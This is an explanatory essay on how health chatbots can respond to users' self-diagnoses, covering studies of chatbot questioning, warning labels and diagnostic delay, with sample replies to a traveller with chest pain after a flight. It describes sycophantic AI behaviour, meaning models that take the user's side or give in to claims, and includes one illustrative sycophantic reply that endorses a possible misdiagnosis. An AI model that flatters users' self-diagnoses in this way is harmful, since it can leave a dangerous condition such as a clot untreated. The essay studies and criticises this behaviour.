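A chatbot can also ask questions that make users re-examine their symptoms. *Mining Evidence about Your Symptoms* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in adults who had never received that diagnosis.

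The first experiment had 104 participants and did not use a chatbot. Those who read five matter-of-fact social media posts about ADHD then rated their own inattention at 18.3 out of 36 on average, compared with 13.4 for those who read about other conditions. Exaggerated posts had no significant effect, apparently because readers didn't recognise themselves in them.

In the second experiment, 100 people rated their symptoms, read the matter-of-fact posts, and then rated their symptoms again, either on an ordinary questionnaire or with one of three chatbots built on GPT-4. The table shows the average inattention scores.

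| Method of second rating | Before posts | After posts | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 13.40 | 15.60 | 2.20 |
| Chatbot without extra questions | 12.12 | 13.08 | 0.96 |
| Chatbot that asks for specific examples | 14.56 | 15.32 | 0.76 |
| Chatbot that asks when the symptom doesn't occur | 15.12 | 15.44 | 0.32 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two chatbots with extra questions worked, because the rise was statistically significant in every group except those two. But they didn't test whether the rise differed between groups. It was only 0.2 points smaller with the chatbot that asked for examples than with the one that asked no extra questions. A rough calculation from the published figures, with 25 people per group, shows no significant difference between any of the chatbots and the questionnaire.

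People who answered the extra questions reported less influence from the posts than people who used the questionnaire. They also reported more mental effort, and one complained that the chatbot took ten times as long. No clinician assessed the participants, so a smaller rise wasn't necessarily more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to people who already suspect a disorder, which includes anyone who brings a self-diagnosis to a chatbot. It is still worth asking "When does it hurt?" and "When doesn't it?", because the answers can provide useful facts regardless of how the questions affect the user's confidence.

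### Do warning labels help?

A company could instead leave its chatbot unchanged and warn users that it tends to agree with them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings on 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each person discussed a real personal conflict with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI. A third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth group's also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

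The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as slightly less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings did not significantly change how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends. The banner that mentioned only AI had no significant effect on anything.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence. Their evidence does not quite establish this, because it does not rule out a small benefit from explicit warnings. They set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect of interest, and their results are compatible with explicit warnings reducing people's belief that they were right by up to 0.2 standard deviations.

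The conversations were about personal conflicts, so the effect on health decisions could differ. But with only a general warning, the traveller still wouldn't learn that the pain could be a clot. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest improving the model's behaviour instead, for example by having it ask questions before it validates the user's view.

### When the user is right

A chatbot that resists every self-diagnosis would repeat a mistake that doctors make. Endometriosis, in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows outside it, can cause severe period pain. *Physician Communication, Repeated Healthcare Encounters, and Diagnostic Delay in Endometriosis*, a 2026 survey of 150 women with the disease, found that they were diagnosed an average of 9.1 years after their first symptoms, having seen an average of 5.2 doctors. *Factors contributing to the delayed diagnosis of endometriosis*,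 a 2025 review, cites studies in which family doctors and other non-specialists often denied the symptoms or explained them away.

*Time to Diagnose Endometriosis* (De Corte, Klinghardt and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies from several regions and found median delays in diagnosis of 0.3 to 12 years, according to *Epidemiology, Risk Factors, Diagnosis, and Comorbidities of Endometriosis* (2026). Some of the delay comes before a woman sees any doctor, often because she has learned to regard the pain as normal.

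People with rare diseases can also wait years for a diagnosis. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region* covers 7,909 Italian patients, 46% of whom waited more than a year. *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases*, a 2026 review, reports an average delay of 4.8 years among 324 patients in Galicia, Spain, and identifies doctors' lack of knowledge or experience as the main cause.

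These studies include only people who turned out to have the disease. They don't show how many had suspected it themselves, or how many other people suspect it wrongly, so a chatbot can't use them to estimate how likely a user with such a suspicion is to be right. They do show that several earlier consultations without a diagnosis are weak evidence against the disease, unless one of the doctors looked for it.

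Training a chatbot to resist users could be especially harmful to people with an undiagnosed disease. In Manoranjan and colleagues' test, models gave in most often when users claimed to have a rare disease and said doctors had dismissed them. A company trying to reduce sycophancy might therefore train its chatbot to distrust people who say this, but many people with an undiagnosed disease would say it truthfully.

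A chatbot can help someone who already has a diagnosis in mind without deciding whether they are right. It can ask what doctors have already tested for, explain what would confirm or rule out the disease, and suggest the right specialist, such as a gynaecologist for suspected endometriosis. In the endometriosis survey, gynaecologists made 87% of the diagnoses.

### Three replies to the traveller

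The replies below are untested illustrations. They answer the original message, in which the traveller suspects a pulled muscle. One reply adopts the self-diagnosis:

> That sounds painful. People often strain a chest muscle lifting heavy bags. Take ibuprofen and rest for a few days. If it gets worse, see a doctor.

The sympathy is harmless. The sentence about bags adds support for the traveller's theory, though they hadn't mentioned lifting anything. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* found that such support can make users more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. The advice to take ibuprofen assumes the pain is from a strain, and the drug may also ease the pain of a clot, which would make the theory look correct. "If it gets worse" gives no warning signs or time limit, so a traveller with a clot and steady pain would stay at home.

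Another reply dismisses the self-diagnosis:

> This isn't a pulled muscle. Sharp chest pain after a long flight means a blood clot in the lung. Go to the emergency department immediately. Please don't try to diagnose yourself.

Nothing in the message rules out a pulled muscle, so the opening is unjustified. The next sentence turns a possibility into a diagnosis. The advice to go to the emergency department is defensible, but a traveller who felt a muscle pull has good reason to distrust the explanation and may ignore the advice too. Telling them not to diagnose themselves also discourages them from explaining why they suspected a muscle.

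The table shows a reply that tests the self-diagnosis, with one sentence in each row.

| Reply | Reason for the sentence |
|---|---|
| A pulled muscle could well explain this. | It takes the theory seriously without confirming it. |
| But a blood clot in the lung can cause the same pain, and long flights make clots more likely. | It names the dangerous alternative and the fact in the traveller's own message that supports it. |
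| Only an examination can tell them apart, so please see a doctor today, even if the pain eases. | It gives an action and a time limit that hold whichever diagnosis is right. It comes before the questions in case the traveller leaves without answering them. |
| Call an ambulance if you get short of breath, feel faint or cough up blood. | This is the safety net, with specific signs and an immediate action. |
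| Is either leg swollen or sore? | The answer helps to separate a clot from a strained chest muscle. |
| What makes you think it's a muscle? | The traveller may know something relevant that they haven't mentioned. |

If the traveller instead writes "I think I have a clot in my lung", the reply would begin by saying that a clot is possible and that a strained muscle can cause the same pain. It would still list the same warning signs and advise seeing a doctor today.

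### Responding to pushback and to a new symptom

Suppose the traveller answers, "No, I'm sure it's just muscular." Patients often resist this kind of advice. In the telephone study, Edwards and colleagues recorded resistance or a mismatched response to 24 of the 93 pieces of safety-netting advice. The chatbot could reply:

> You may be right. But nothing you've told me rules out a clot, so I still think you should see a doctor today. Has a doctor or a scan already ruled one out? If not, is anything making it hard for you to go?

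The chatbot can say "You may be right" without conceding anything new, because it already considered a strain likely. In the next sentence, it keeps its advice and gives the reason for it. By asking about a scan, it shows the traveller what kind of information would change its answer. It asks the last question in case the real objection is cost, time or fear.

If the traveller insists again without giving any new information, the chatbot should briefly repeat its advice. It shouldn't stop mentioning a possible clot, switch to a third diagnosis or exaggerate the danger to win the argument.

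Now suppose the traveller writes that one calf has been swollen since the flight. The chatbot should change its advice:

> That makes this more urgent. A swollen calf after a flight can mean a clot in the leg, and part of it can travel to the lungs. Go to the emergency department now, and don't drive yourself. Tell the staff about the flight, the chest pain and the calf.

The opening makes clear that the new fact changed the advice, even though a strain may still be the most likely diagnosis. The last sentence gives the traveller facts to pass on instead of a diagnosis, because a diagnosis might lead the next doctor to stop looking too early.

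The chatbot should also take reassuring facts into account. If the traveller says pressing on the sore spot hurts, the chatbot should say that this makes a strain somewhat more likely. It should still advise an examination today, because a clot can cause the same tenderness.
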